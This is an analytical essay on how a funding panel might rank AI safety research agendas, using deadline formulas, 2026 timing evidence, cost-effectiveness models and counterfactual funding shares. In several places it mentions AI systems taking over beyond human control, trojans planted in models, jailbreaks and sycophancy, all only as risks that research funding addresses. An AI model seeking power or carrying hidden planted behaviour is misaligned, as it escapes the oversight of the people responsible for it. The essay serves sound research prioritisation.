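The slow agenda has to be at least 1.25 times as effective as the quick one if *q* is 20%, twice as effective if *q* is 50%, and ten times as effective if *q* is 90%. A moderate chance of an early danger is therefore no reason to give up on slow research if it would achieve much more than quick research when it came in time.

Security of model weights is probably the quickest of the four agendas, and alignment theory is probably the slowest. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that fixing security at the leading developers would take at least some months, possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The formula slightly overrates quick agendas, because defenses built next year may not stop the much more capable attackers of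 2040.

Deadlines also differ by scenario. Misuse needs only an AI system good enough to help a skilled attacker, whereas a takeover needs systems that people can't stop. If misuse becomes possible years before a takeover does, a panel should set an earlier deadline for evaluations than for alignment theory.

### Evidence on timing from late 2026

Both surveys predate the most discussed recent evidence on timing. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

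The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It is also unclear how far the result applies to complex work without clear right answers. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

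Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks it points to much shorter timelines and explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress can double only if algorithms improve about two to three times as fast.
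2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. That brings the speed-up in researchers' work to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The main question is whether it will, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk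 from the models of mid-July was low.

A few days later, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In an interview published the next week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down.

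Those conditions matter to a panel because they make the deadline partly a matter of choice. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods, though he admits that few people share this view. He argues that if a developer slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. If he is right, weight security would also make a pause less risky, and a pause would give slow research such as alignment theory time to finish.

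In late November, forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated how likely AI was to improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

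This disagreement might not change a ranking, though it looks large. If a panel uses their figures for *q* in the formula above, a slow agenda has to be 1.25 times as effective as a quick one on Erdil's view and at least twice as effective on Kokotajlo's. If Kokotajlo's figure were exactly 50%, they would disagree about the order only if the slow agenda were between 1.25 and two times as effective. That range widens quickly as his figure rises above 50%. At 80%, the slow agenda would have to be five times as effective.

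People also disagree about what happens once the technology exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would limit what one can infer from METR's result. Cotra had noticed a similar division in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (February 2026), where she suspected that many people who worry little about AI catastrophes expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

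Slow social change would delay some scenarios more than others. If AI systems could take over only after companies and governments had given them a great deal of power, slow adoption would leave more time for interpretability and alignment theory. But a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't have to wait for hospitals or ministries to reorganize, and slow institutions would be late to defend against the attack. A panelist persuaded by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan might therefore set the takeover deadline many years later but leave the misuse deadline unchanged.

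A research program that would have taken ten years at the 2025 pace might also take far fewer if AI did much of the work. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while they are becoming superintelligent. But METR's result covers well-specified tasks, and much of alignment theory consists of working out what the task is. An assessment paper would have to use the same assumptions about AI's help when estimating how long an agenda will take and how soon the danger will arrive. Assuming that AI speeds up only the danger would make every slow agenda look worse than it is.

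### One set of weights or several rankings

A panel facing this disagreement could agree on one set of weights for the scenarios and deadlines and publish a single ranking, or it could publish a ranking for each combination of scenario and deadline and let the funder choose. The table gives hypothetical benefits per dollar for three agendas in two possible futures.

| Agenda | Misuse within three years | Takeover after ten years | Average with equal weights |
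|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Weight security | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alignment theory | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Weight security comes second in both futures but first on average. A funder who saw only the two rankings and funded the winner of each would overlook it. Rankings also omit the size of the benefits, so a reader can see that evaluations fall from first place to third between the two futures, but not that their benefit falls by nine-tenths.

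A single list has the opposite fault, because it would present one fragile guess about the future as a finding about research. Weight security ranks first only if the early misuse scenario gets between 40% and about 56% of the weight. Alignment theory ranks first below that range, and evaluations rank first above it. The estimates in both surveys span a much wider range. The panel would also have to decide how to combine its members' guesses.

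The best choice is probably to publish the benefits in each future, much as the 2012 work gave a ratio for each discount rate, along with the panel's weights and the range of weights over which the top agenda stays first. With four agendas, two scenarios and two deadlines, this would require 16 estimates instead of four.

The extra work of publishing separate estimates would be useful when the evidence changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people revising their timelines within two weeks of METR's study. A panel that had published only a single list would have had to meet again to revise it, but a funder with the separate estimates could have changed only the weights.

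## How much a dollar of research lowers the risk

The earlier comparison of interpretability with evaluations assumed that $100 million spent on interpretability would remove 0.2% of the takeover risk. An assessment paper would have to derive such a number from estimates for each step between spending and lower risk. Money pays for researchers' time, their time may produce a result, developers may adopt the result, and its use may make a catastrophe less likely.

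### From money to risk

This calculation uses the option template. At $500,000 per researcher-year, $100 million buys 200 researcher-years. If that much work has a 20% chance of producing a method that works, developers are 50% likely to use it, and using it would remove 2% of the takeover risk, the expected reduction is 0.2% of that risk. If developers were only 10% likely to use the method, the expected reduction would be 0.04%.

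The evidence is best for the first step in the chain, how much research time a dollar buys. Payrolls show what researchers cost, and there are counts of how many people work in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), for example, found the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at 45 organizations doing policy, governance and other non-technical work. An author could probably estimate the cost of a year of one researcher's work to within a factor of two.

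The output of a researcher-year is harder to estimate, partly because researchers differ so much in productivity. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a career calculator that a university student published in 2026, cites a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the more prolific half of the faculty produced almost 85% of the output. But the study measured academic output, and a field can publish a lot without reducing the risk.

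An author could estimate adoption from how often developers have used earlier safety methods. That would help with evaluations and weight security, but alignment theory has no finished product for developers to adopt or reject. There is no direct evidence for the last step, from adoption to lower risk, because the catastrophes haven't happened. In his model of optimal spending, Jones had to assume how much spending would reduce the risk. The career calculator's author writes of the whole effect of research on risk that "nobody has measured it empirically".

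### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a detailed model of the first step to compare programs that draw people into AI safety research, from a fellowship for high school students to a party at a conference. The center measured each program's benefits in *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

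For each participant, the model adds up the research of a 60-year career:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over the years of (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

*Scientist-equivalence* weights people by type of job, counting a research scientist as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. *Ability* is the number of hours of an average researcher's work that the Center would trade for one hour of a particular person's work. *Relevance* compares research topics in the same way, with adversarial robustness set at 1. The Center gave a relevance of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model, and 0 to some other topics. The time discount makes research done a year from now worth 20% less than research done today.

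The benefit of a program is the participants' QARYs with the program minus their QARYs without it. Suppose a funder pays $500,000 for a scientist with an ability of 10 to spend a year on trojans instead of an irrelevant topic. That would be worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs (ability times relevance), but discounting within the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce it to 84, or about 170 QARYs per $1 million.

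| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
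| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Atlas comes last partly because it is expensive and partly because its participants are young. Before the adjustments for discounting, productivity and people leaving the field, it scored 340. At a discount of 20% a year, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. The Center chose that rate because new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI models might prefer later research and so rank student programs higher. Atlas also had aims besides technical research, which the model does not include.

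The social event's score has drawn the most suspicion. The event cost about $15 per person, many of the guests were professors, and the Center assumed that attending would shift their later research very slightly toward safety. A reader who went through the code found that it raised the average relevance of a guest's research by a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.257, which gave a gain of about half a QARY per guest. The reader was reasonably surprised that a party could achieve this much, since the Center's rough count of guests included people who stayed for just over five minutes. The result is also of little use to a funder, because a budget of $100 million would pay for about 19,000 such events.

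The Center based its weights on a survey of people who run such programs and on its own staff's judgment. It described most of its assumptions about student programs as first guesses made after a moment's thought. Reasonable changes in labor costs or job prospects barely affected the student results, but switching between two plausible views of how relevant a research topic is could change a program's benefit a thousandfold.

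This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model to rank agendas. Suppose a panel compares a year of the same scientist's time on interpretability with a year on alignment theory. Job type, ability, productivity, discounting and cost are the same for both, so they cancel. If the panel has given interpretability a relevance of 10 and alignment theory a relevance of 20, alignment theory comes out exactly twice as good. The panel therefore has to put in the relative worth of the two agendas, which is what it was supposed to find. For example, the Center gave the prize for detecting trojans a score of 390. It then scored an imaginary prize that was similar but had a smaller award and a different topic, keeping AI systems from seeking power. It gave that topic a relevance of 100, and the score came to 9,900.

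The Center considered estimating the effect on existential risk directly, but limited its measure to research because going further would require strong assumptions about how research years turn into safety. That limit was sensible for its purpose. When several programs would recruit people to the same agenda at about the same time, the agenda's relevance and the discount rate largely cancel, and the Center can use its model to rank the programs by countable things, such as cost per participant.

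### Models that go all the way to risk

Newer models do estimate the effect on risk, but the estimates are mostly assumptions. The career calculator assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done lowers the risk by 5%, a figure from the low end of a range that a commenter suggested on an online forum. It puts the field's total at roughly 15,000 researcher-years. Spending $100 million would buy another 200, about a fiftieth of a doubling, and so remove about 0.1% of the risk. That is half of what the interpretability example assumed, and it would be the same for any agenda. The calculator's other results need caution because in May 2026 its author reported having attributed a 0.75% risk of catastrophe to a forecasting group that had actually estimated 25%, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

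*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, shows how much the result depends on this kind of assumption. Its low estimate gives the whole field a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 1%, and its middle estimate gives it a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, which makes the expected effect 250 times larger. The two estimates also assume different numbers of researchers and years of life at stake, so the benefit per researcher is 830 years of life in the low estimate and 5 million in the middle one.

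Both of those figures are averages over the whole field, but a funder needs to know the marginal effect. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made this point about a similar calculation, saying that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would. If each doubling of a field brings the same benefit, and the field is now 100 times the size at which it first became useful, the average benefit per researcher is 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) times the marginal benefit.

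In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, took a broader approach with a tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, using numbers that the user can change. In May 2026 it launched a fund that uses a more elaborate model to divide donations. For each charitable fund it might support, the model estimates the benefit of the next dollar and how quickly that benefit falls as more money arrives. A panel would want the same estimates for each research agenda. But the model rates whole funds rather than individual agendas, and where data are missing, Rethink Priorities' staff make their own estimates from existing research and expert opinion.

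| Model | Measure of benefit | Where the link from research to risk comes from | Can it rank agendas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Research years | The model has no such link | Only by the relevance the user enters |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* | Equivalent charitable donations | Assumption of 5% per doubling | No |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | Years of life | Assumed chance and size of the effect | No |
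| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Welfare over six periods of time | Data where available, otherwise staff estimates | No, it compares funds |

None of the four has a separate figure for adoption. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from advanced technology, has published an abstract for a project closer to what a panel needs. The researchers planned to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of different kinds of AI safety work under several scenarios, allowing for diminishing returns and using inputs from past forecasts and experts. They expected direct safety work to look best if human-level AI is near, and theory to look better if it is far off.

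### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays that began in 2014, Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a justification for the rule that each doubling of research does equal good. People can estimate the cost of solving some problems fairly well, such as giving every child a laptop. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows the cost even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for the second kind is that we should give no tenfold range of costs, such as $100 million to $1 billion, more than a 30% chance of containing the true cost.

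He models such a problem as having a single spending threshold. Spending less achieves nothing, and reaching the threshold solves the problem completely. Because the threshold is unknown, he gives it a log-uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible cost *a* and a highest plausible cost *b*. If *a* is $1 million and *b* is $10 billion, the threshold has a 25% chance of lying in each of the four tenfold ranges between them.

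Now suppose the world has spent *x* without success, and a funder is considering another *d*.

1. Before anyone started, the chance that the threshold lay between *x* and *x* + *d* was ln((*x* + *d*)/*x*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. The chance that it lay anywhere above *x* was ln(*b*/*x*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*).
3. Failure so far shows that it does lie above *x*. The chance that the extra money solves the problem is therefore the first quantity divided by the second:

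ln((*x* + *d*)/*x*) ÷ ln(*b*/*x*)

The lowest plausible cost *a* cancels out, so the panel doesn't need to estimate it. If *b* is $10 billion, an extra $10 million has a 2.1% chance of solving a problem on which the world has spent $100 million, and a 0.43% chance if the world has spent $1 billion. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Spent so far | Highest cost $10 billion | Highest cost $100 billion | Highest cost $1 trillion |
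|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 6.5% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| $100 million | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| $1 billion | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.14% |

Experts would find the highest plausible cost the hardest input to estimate, but it has surprisingly little effect. When the world has spent $100 million, making the highest cost 100 times larger only halves the chance of success. Past spending, which an accountant could estimate, matters far more. The formula therefore favors neglected agendas without requiring anyone to judge how promising they are.

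The formula assumes that $10 billion would certainly be enough. If the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that any sum up to $10 billion would solve the problem, it should multiply the result by 0.3, so 2.1% becomes 0.6%. A panel might well do this for alignment theory, since some problems have no solution.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) uses the same reasoning to limit how much tractability can vary. If a problem has a 10% chance of being solved when the world doubles its effort, a problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and people rarely find such an opportunity. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same 10% chance, and Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A hundredfold range is reassuring for someone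 choosing between causes whose importance differs 1,000-fold, but it offers little help to a panel ranking agendas that all address the same catastrophe, because it is wide enough to put four agendas in any order.

The log-uniform distribution is also a convenience, as Cotton-Barratt says. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems follows the kind of curve he proposed. Because the distribution has a sharp upper limit, a long record of failure can make the next grant look better. With *b* at $10 billion, the chance that the next $10 million succeeds falls until spending reaches about $3.7 billion, then rises. After $9 billion spent without success, it is 1.1%, more than twice what it was at $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt's alternative, the Pareto distribution, has no upper limit, so the chance keeps falling. If a panel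 chose a Pareto distribution that matched the log-uniform result at $100 million, the log-uniform chance would be twice as high as the Pareto chance at $1 billion and more than 40 times as high at $9 billion. The simple formula is therefore safest when spending on an agenda is still a small part of its plausible cost.

### Solving the problem in time

A chance of success is not yet a benefit. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt points out that if one funder doesn't solve a problem, others usually will later, so extra money mostly brings the solution forward. For a quick estimate he suggests:

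Benefit per dollar = *p* × *B* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

Here *B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is what the world now spends on the problem each year, *z* is what it has spent so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. For fusion he guesses a yearly benefit of $1 trillion, yearly spending of $5 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times what it has so far. These guesses give a benefit of $22 per dollar spent.

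This is a version of the time-gained template, with the speed-up calculated instead of assumed, and it has the same problem with deadlines. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) considers the case where a solution counts only if it comes in time. The chance of success then depends on the total that everyone will have spent by the deadline. Suppose the world has spent $100 million on an agenda and will have spent $3 billion by the time the first dangerous systems appear. Adding $10 million raises the chance of a solution in time by ln(3,010/3,000) ÷ ln(100), or 0.07%, about 1/29 of the 2.1% calculated earlier. The gain is smaller because, in most cases where the $10 million would have solved the problem today, later funders would have solved it before the deadline anyway.

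finm's main warning is against treating a best guess of difficulty as exact. Suppose an author guesses that a solution costs $1 billion and expects other funders to spend $995 million in time. Taken literally, these figures mean that a $10 million grant would certainly save the day. If the cost could lie anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion on a logarithmic scale, the grant adds only 0.2% to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt replied that exact guesses can mislead in the other direction too. If others will spend only $500 million, the same author would conclude that the grant is useless, when it would add 0.4%.

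### One finish line or many problems

Most research agendas can partly succeed. An interpretability method that finds a third of the dangerous faults in a model has some value, and researchers can improve it later. Cotton-Barratt addresses this in another essay, about a field made up of many separate problems. He assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

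If ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten about $10 million and ten about $100 million, researchers who start with the easiest will spend about $10 million on the first group, $100 million on the second and $1 billion on the third. Each group yields roughly the same total benefit, so each tenfold increase in spending does about as much good as the one before. The same is true of each doubling. The logarithmic formula still holds, but 2.1% now means 2.1% of the remaining benefit instead of a 2.1% chance of all of it. The two are equivalent for a panel that maximizes expected benefit.

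The result is only approximate. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers don't know how hard any problem is and work on all of them at once. Doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 should have halved the benefit of the next unit, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because few problems remained and each was getting more attention. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He expects the approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field. This matters for AI safety because alignment theory, at least, is probably still near its beginning.

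*Part 4* (2015) compared the rule with data on drug approvals, the fall in manufacturing costs with experience, and other records of progress, and found support for it. Drug approvals are a much easier test than AI safety, though, because a regulator decides what counts as a success. Kwa cites a record of mathematical conjectures, where success is also clearly defined. Mathematicians proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict.

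The model fits some of the four agendas better than others. Alignment theory comes closest to the original, single-threshold version, since a proof with one step missing may be worth very little. Interpretability looks more like a field of many problems, but a single threshold would model it better if one discovery were worth more than all the others.

Securing model weights consists largely of known tasks that suppliers can price, so an author need not assume logarithmic returns. A comment on Kwa's essay gives a similar example. At the start of the Covid pandemic, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have delivered one to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

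Evaluations don't fit either version well, because Cotton-Barratt's formulas are for problems that need solving only once. Each new AI model needs testing, often with harder tests, and much of the money spent on testing last year's models doesn't reduce the work needed to test this year's.

### When money is not what is missing

The difficulty formula also holds the price of research constant. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that labor is less flexible than money. Suppose that doubling an agenda's budget yields only 50% more research, because the best people already work on it. Then 10% more money yields just under 6% more research. If an author assumes that success will take at most a hundred times the research done so far, the chance of success from the extra $10 million falls from 2.1% to 1.2%.

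In some fields an extra grant would buy nothing at first. Another commenter on Kwa's essay looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat but dropped the cause because there were no organizations to fund. Time can also be a bottleneck. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents an online tool, based on one of Cotton-Barratt's methods, that asks users what share of the bad outcomes they would expect to avert by doubling the number of people working on AI safety. A reader objected that people who join late can't make up for missing early work, because some research has to happen in sequence. The tool's makers thought this would change the answer less than tenfold, but they expected the answer itself to be right only to within a few factors of ten, which is too rough to separate most agendas.

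The career calculator provides some evidence on people as a bottleneck in AI safety. It estimates that applications to MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers, have been growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in the field has been growing only 1.25-fold. Many people evidently want to do this work and can't yet get in, but the figures don't show why. There may be too few jobs, which money could fix quickly, or too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, which money could fix only slowly. Some applicants may also be unsuited to the work.

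If supervision is the problem, a grant for alignment theory might do more good by training people than by trying to hire them. In the Center for AI Safety's model, undergraduate stipends produce twice as many research years per dollar as paying an established scientist, even after discounting. But most of those students would do their research many years from now, so a panel that expected a takeover within three years would expect almost none of it in time.

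## Work that would happen anyway, and research that adds risk

The estimates so far assume that the research happens only because of the grant and that it never does harm, but either assumption could be wrong. The *counterfactual share* is the part of the funded work that nobody would have done without the grant. Differences in this share can outweigh large differences in quality.

Suppose project A brings $20 in benefits per dollar and project B brings $10. There is an 80% chance that an AI company will pay for A if the funder doesn't, but nobody else would pay for B. The counterfactual share is 20% for A and 100% for B, so a grant to A adds $4 per dollar, while a grant to B adds $10. A is the better choice only if the company's chance of paying is below 50%.

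This calculation ignores what the company does with the money it saves. If the company spends the savings on another safety project that returns $8 per dollar, the grant to A adds $4 + 0.8 × $8 = $10.40, slightly more than the grant to B. If the company spends them on training a larger model, the grant may do harm. When a grant displaces another safety philanthropy's money, that money will probably stay in the field, so displacing a philanthropist usually wastes less than displacing a company.

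Grants can also draw researchers away from other safety work, so a new group that hires mainly from other safety groups adds much less research to the field than it produces.

### Who pays for safety research

Donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026.

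The table combines those figures with estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | AI risk, mostly through advice to donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
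| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly AI's existential risk |

The bulletin's figures, including those for the smaller funders it lists, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure also covers much more than AI safety research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but model safety is only one of its four areas.

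Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes began paying for research. Philanthropy has grown so fast since then that it may be ahead again. The UK AI Security Institute created one of the larger public efforts, the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that comes partly from philanthropists and companies.

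Companies may well be the largest spenders on safety research, though they disclose the least about it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that rate, a developer that spends $10 billion on research computing would spend $600 million of it on safety. But the 6% figure covers only one company in one week, relies on that company's own definition of safety work, and leaves out salaries. The effort looks small by headcount. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

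All these sources of money could shrink together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen also suspects that several major safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. After such a crash, a funder with cash in reserve would have a much higher counterfactual share. But one of Chen's commenters suggests that safety funding might also be worth much less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

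### What companies will fund themselves

A developer keeps much of the gain from a more capable model, while the gains from safety go largely to everyone else. In a lecture on human extinction published by the Australian Treasury, the government minister Andrew Leigh gives this as the basic reason to expect too little safety spending. But how much a developer gains from safety research varies by agenda, and so does the share of funded work that would not have happened anyway.

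Securing model weights protects the developer's own property. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A defense that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $20 million to the developer and $220 million to the world. If it costs $10 million, the developer should buy it anyway, so a grant for it would achieve nothing. If it costs $30 million, the developer will refuse, and a grant would return about $7 per dollar. A funder should therefore pay only for security beyond what a company would choose for itself, such as defenses against foreign intelligence agencies.

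Developers also have reasons to fund interpretability, because it could help them find faults in their products and because much of it requires access to their best models. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, companies are well placed to do research that needs such access and a lot of computing power, but have less of an advantage in conceptual and theoretical work. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project to support outside research. Grants for interpretability work that can be done on freely available models probably have a higher counterfactual share than grants for work inside a leading company.

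Evaluations fall in between, because developers want to know what their models can do but have less reason to pay for tests that might delay a release. They do allow some outside evaluation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A grant could help such assessors stay independent of the companies they assess.

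Alignment theory offers a company the least immediate profit, which made a counterfactual share near 100% more plausible before 2026. Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organization for "rigorous alignment research". It also approved an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. If $20 million had previously gone into theory, and $10 billion would certainly be enough to solve the problem, the difficulty formula gives the next $10 million a 6.5% chance of success. After another $160 million has been spent without success, the next $10 million has about a 1.3% chance.

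Coefficient Giving is a large funder, but it expects to keep rejecting good proposals and says staff time is the main limit on its impact. A small funder could look for projects that Coefficient Giving's staff have no time to investigate. It would probably add less by giving to a research organization that others already fund, such as FAR.AI, which had more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

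A single grant's counterfactual share also differs from that of philanthropy as a whole. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that groups like Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy. That is probably true, but Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so another donor's $1 million would change much less than philanthropy as a whole does.

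The most neglected work may not be on the panel's list. In a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that companies and philanthropists favor technical research over policy. The review's summary includes a quick estimate that funding for getting safety ideas adopted is less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens did not seriously try to measure the gap, and he strongly favors advocacy. But his point applies to all four agendas, because research prevents harm only if a developer adopts it.

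### Safety research that improves capabilities

The counterfactual share can reduce a project's benefit to zero but not below. Research that adds risk can have a negative benefit, and a ranking that leaves out the added risk could put a harmful project first. If the research would have happened anyway, its side effects would have too, so the counterfactual share applies to the harm as well as the benefit:

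BCR = counterfactual share × (benefit − harm) ÷ cost

One way safety research can do harm is by also making AI systems more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models also do better on safety benchmarks. It covered 26 chat models of the time and combined each model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score, which it then correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that both scores put the models in the same order, and −100% that the orders were opposite.

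| What the safety benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizing what is ethical in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
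| Resisting prompts written to get around a model's rules | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capabilities. They warned of "safetywashing", in which developers or researchers present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. Researchers applying for grants have a reason to do this, and someone writing an assessment paper might have the same reason.

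These correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on some safety tests even if nobody has worked on safety. They do not show that safety research makes models more capable, so they are better evidence about the counterfactual share than about added risk. Developers will probably fix a problem that shrinks as models improve, whether or not a philanthropist pays. The negative correlations point to problems that grow with capability, such as knowledge useful for weapons, and work on those looks like a better use of a grant.

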